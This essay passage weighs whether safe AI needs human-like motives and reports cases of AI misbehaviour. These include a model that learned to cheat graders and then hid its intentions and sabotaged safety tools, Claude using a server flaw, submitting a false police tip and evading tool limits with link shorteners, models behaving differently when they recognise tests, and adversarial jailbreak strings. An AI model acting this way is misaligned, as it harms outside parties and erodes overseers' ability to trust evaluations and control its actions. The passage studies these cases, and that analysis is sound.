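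But sincerely doing what the developers want also works on every kind of task. Training on varied tasks favours general strategies over narrow ones, and pleasing the grader scores better than sincerity only where the grader makes mistakes. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a tendency for behaviours that start out stronger to be reinforced more, so the characters a model learned in pretraining may affect which habits grow.

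Learning to cheat a grader can also change the character. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a 2025 study in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks. After learning to cheat, the model also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do any of it. This looks like emergent misalignment again, with cheating in place of insecure code. The two sources of behaviour are therefore hard to separate in practice.

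### Real websites

Claude has also misbehaved outside constructed scenarios. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

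Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic more than two months later.

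A person who sends the police a false tip usually wants something, such as attention or revenge, but Claude apparently only had a task to complete. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Determined people do this too, but most would hesitate to do it in a murder inquiry. Claude seems to have lacked something that would have made a person stop, rather than to have been driven by hostility.

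Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake connected it to the real internet. Anthropic says that these incidents had minimal impact and were much less serious than some earlier ones. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as bad, which is reassuring about how often such incidents happen, though only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look.

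### Reasons to apply the record

The argument that safe AI needs human-like motives has the same form as Bar-Hillel's argument about translation. Its premises are that people treat one another decently because of sympathy, conscience and the wish for approval, and that the known ways to control a powerful AI without these motives seem to fail. The conclusion is that a safe AI must have them. As in the earlier cases, this follows only if no other design would work, and nobody has a proof that covers designs not yet thought of.

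The list is also short and new. Researchers worked on machine translation and vision for decades before the methods that succeeded became practical. Bengio's group proposed its predictor only in 2025, and few people have worked on making superintelligent AI safe for very long. An unconceived alternative is more likely in such a young field than in one that thousands of people have searched.

Humans are the only known example of minds kept decent by such motives, and their example supports the claim less than it seems to. Some people behave morally with little intuitive grasp of what others feel, while others have every normal human motive and commit atrocities. In humans, these motives also restrain temptations that an AI might lack.

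The record also raises doubt about whether designers would have to build the motives in. Language models picked up human-like personalities from text, much as they picked up grammar, without anyone programming a social instinct. This doesn't affect Byrnes's argument, which is about brain-like AI.

How much this record matters depends on how the claim is worded. Hinton's original call for maternal instincts names a particular mechanism, and claims of that kind have fared badly. A requirement that an AI give some weight to people's interests is much less specific, and similar claims have mostly held up.

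### Where safety differs

A machine only has to succeed once, or at least fairly often, to refute a claim about ability, but a safe AI has to avoid disaster every time. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes a related distinction between tests of what a model can do and tests of its propensity to cause harm. In most of the AI cases, machines reached human ability well before human reliability, so the record is most encouraging about ability, which matters less for safety than reliability does.

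Reliability is also much harder to demonstrate. Passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that a model fails less than about 0.3% of the time. If it faced the same choice a million times, it could still fail about 3,000 times. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

Another difference is the cost of a failed attempt. A chess program that loses has cost its programmers some time, and they can try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people will have to make superintelligent AI safe on the first critical try, because a failure could leave nobody in a position to make a second. Suppose each new design has a probability *p* of being safe, and each failure has a probability *c* of ending all further attempts. If researchers can otherwise keep trying, and can recognise success, their chance of ever reaching a safe design is

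*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*).

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success (*p*) and failures are harmless, people who keep trying are certain to succeed eventually. If one failure in ten rules out further attempts, their chance falls to 71%, and if every failure does, it falls to 20%. The history of chess, Go and vision comes entirely from cases where failure was harmless.

Developers have been able to recover from failures so far. Anthropic, for example, could notify the police about the false tip and change Claude's training. Developers can also make many such mistakes with weak models before they build a strong one, which is a good reason to expect some progress. But what they learn will help with the strong model only if it carries over, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

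Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that wants to please its grader may score very well on alignment tests, so the scores cannot distinguish it from a model that shares its developers' aims. The two would behave differently when no grader was watching, or when the grader no longer had power over the model. Passing one test is also weak evidence about other kinds of conduct. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards got perfect scores on the blackmail tests, yet Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip.

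Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

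Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the score in opposite directions. A test that makes models look less safe than they are is less dangerous than one that makes them look safer, but in both cases the score is a poor guide to real use.

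No such comparison is possible for the most important situation, in which an AI could actually take control, because a very capable model may recognize a fake opportunity and it is too dangerous to offer a real one.

The remaining non-human failures also matter more for safety than for Go, where a rare blind spot only loses a game. Language models have blind spots like the one that let an amateur beat the Go program KataGo. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Attackers will look for even rare blind spots in a safety rule, and an AI searching for a way to reach its goal may find one without any attacker.

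All these objections also apply to human-like motives. If training gave an AI sympathy, its idea of suffering might have gaps as strange as KataGo's, its kindness might depend on the grader, and nobody could test it safely at full power. The objections are strong reasons not to infer from the record that safe AI will come easily, but they are not evidence that human-like motives are necessary or would be enough.

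### Finding another way in time

Even if some other way to make AI safe exists, people may not find it before they need it. Minsky and Papert knew in 1969 that networks with more layers could do more, but an efficient way to train them did not become widely known until 1986, and such a network first won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Bar-Hillel was wrong that machine translation would never match qualified translators, but a government that needed it by 1970 would have done better to plan without it.

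Those cases had no deadline. In AI safety, the deadline depends on how quickly companies build more powerful systems, and they may not wait for a safe design. As an invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that a safe design without human-like motives exists, a 30% chance that researchers would find it in time if it does, and a 50% chance that companies would then use it. The chance that such a design is found in time and used is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5%. Someone who accepted these figures would be nearly sure that a safe design doesn't require human-like motives, but could still expect things to go badly.

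The same multiplication applies to human-like motives. Hinton doesn't know how to build a maternal AI, and Byrnes expects his own plan to fail, so a short deadline does not by itself favour their approach. Pretraining might favour it for language models, because it already supplies human concepts and characters, including some decent ones. Developers could reasonably start from these because they are available, without believing that nothing else could work. They would then have to preserve the decent character through reinforcement learning, which in o3's case made promises depend on the grader.
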